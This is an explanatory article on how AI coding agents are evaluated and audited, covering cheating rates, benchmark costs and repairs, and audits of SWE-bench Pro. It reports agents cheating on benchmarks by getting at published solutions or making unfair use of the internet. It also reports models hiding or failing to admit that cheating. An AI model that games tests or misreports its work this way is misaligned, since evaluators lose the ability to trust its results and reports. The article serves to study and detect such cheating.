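Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted. If developers trained models to avoid those traps, the rate could fall without the models becoming more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate of almost zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Even if a rate of 0.8% per opportunity were accurate, the chance of cheating at least once in 100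 independent opportunities would be about 55%.

### The case for test-based scores

Tests are usually cheap to run. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the data company's own code. One agent cost $0.24 a trial, so running it three times on every task cost less than $50. But one run on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, took 19 days and cost $2,600.

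Tests also apply the same standard to every model, and anyone with the tasks and software can repeat the measurement. Human reviewers are less consistent: they accepted only 68% of changes that had already been merged. METR objects to treating a score of 60% as proof that a model can resolve 60% of real issues, but not to using benchmarks to compare models.

Engineers can repair tests when they find a fault. SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench, and OpenAI considers it to have been a strong measure of progress early on. After agents found ways to obtain solutions in SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described a version that hides the project's history and blocks network access.

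Such repairs cannot remove what a model remembers from training, but new private tasks can avoid the problem, which is why Cognition keeps its tasks unpublished. Private tasks can also match the work somebody cares about and show differences that a score from Python projects could not. In Snowflake's tests, agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone but only 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++.

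These are good reasons to keep using tests, particularly for comparing versions of an agent on the same tasks. But METR's objection still stands, because a measure that is easy to run and consistent can still be consistently wrong about whether a change is fit to merge.

### What auditors do

NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, so an audit should start with the benchmark. Snowflake confirms that each task's tests fail without the real fix and pass with it, then runs 11 automatic checks and reviews the task for ways to cheat.

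In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. The agents therefore seem to have undercounted the fault that lets bad work pass. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

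Auditors also check the answers with hidden tests. *BAITBENCH* plants a shortcut in the data an agent can see but not in a hidden set, so a much lower score on the hidden set suggests the agent used the shortcut. But hidden tests are not always the best detector. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, and verified the results against human review. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

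Reading the trajectory can expose cheating that leaves no trace in the final answer, such as copying a published solution. When scoring version 1.1, Cognition gave zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The AI Security Institute combines a language-model monitor with manual review. Asking the model whether it cheated works poorly. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), models named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because some models wrote very little about the steps in question.

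Experts can estimate how much of an agent's accepted work is usable by reviewing a random sample. Suppose maintainers review 100 randomly chosen changes that passed the tests, spend half an hour on each, and would merge 50. The 95% confidence interval for the share they would merge is then about 40% to 60%. The review takes 50 hours, not much more than a maintainer spent on a single FrontierCode task.
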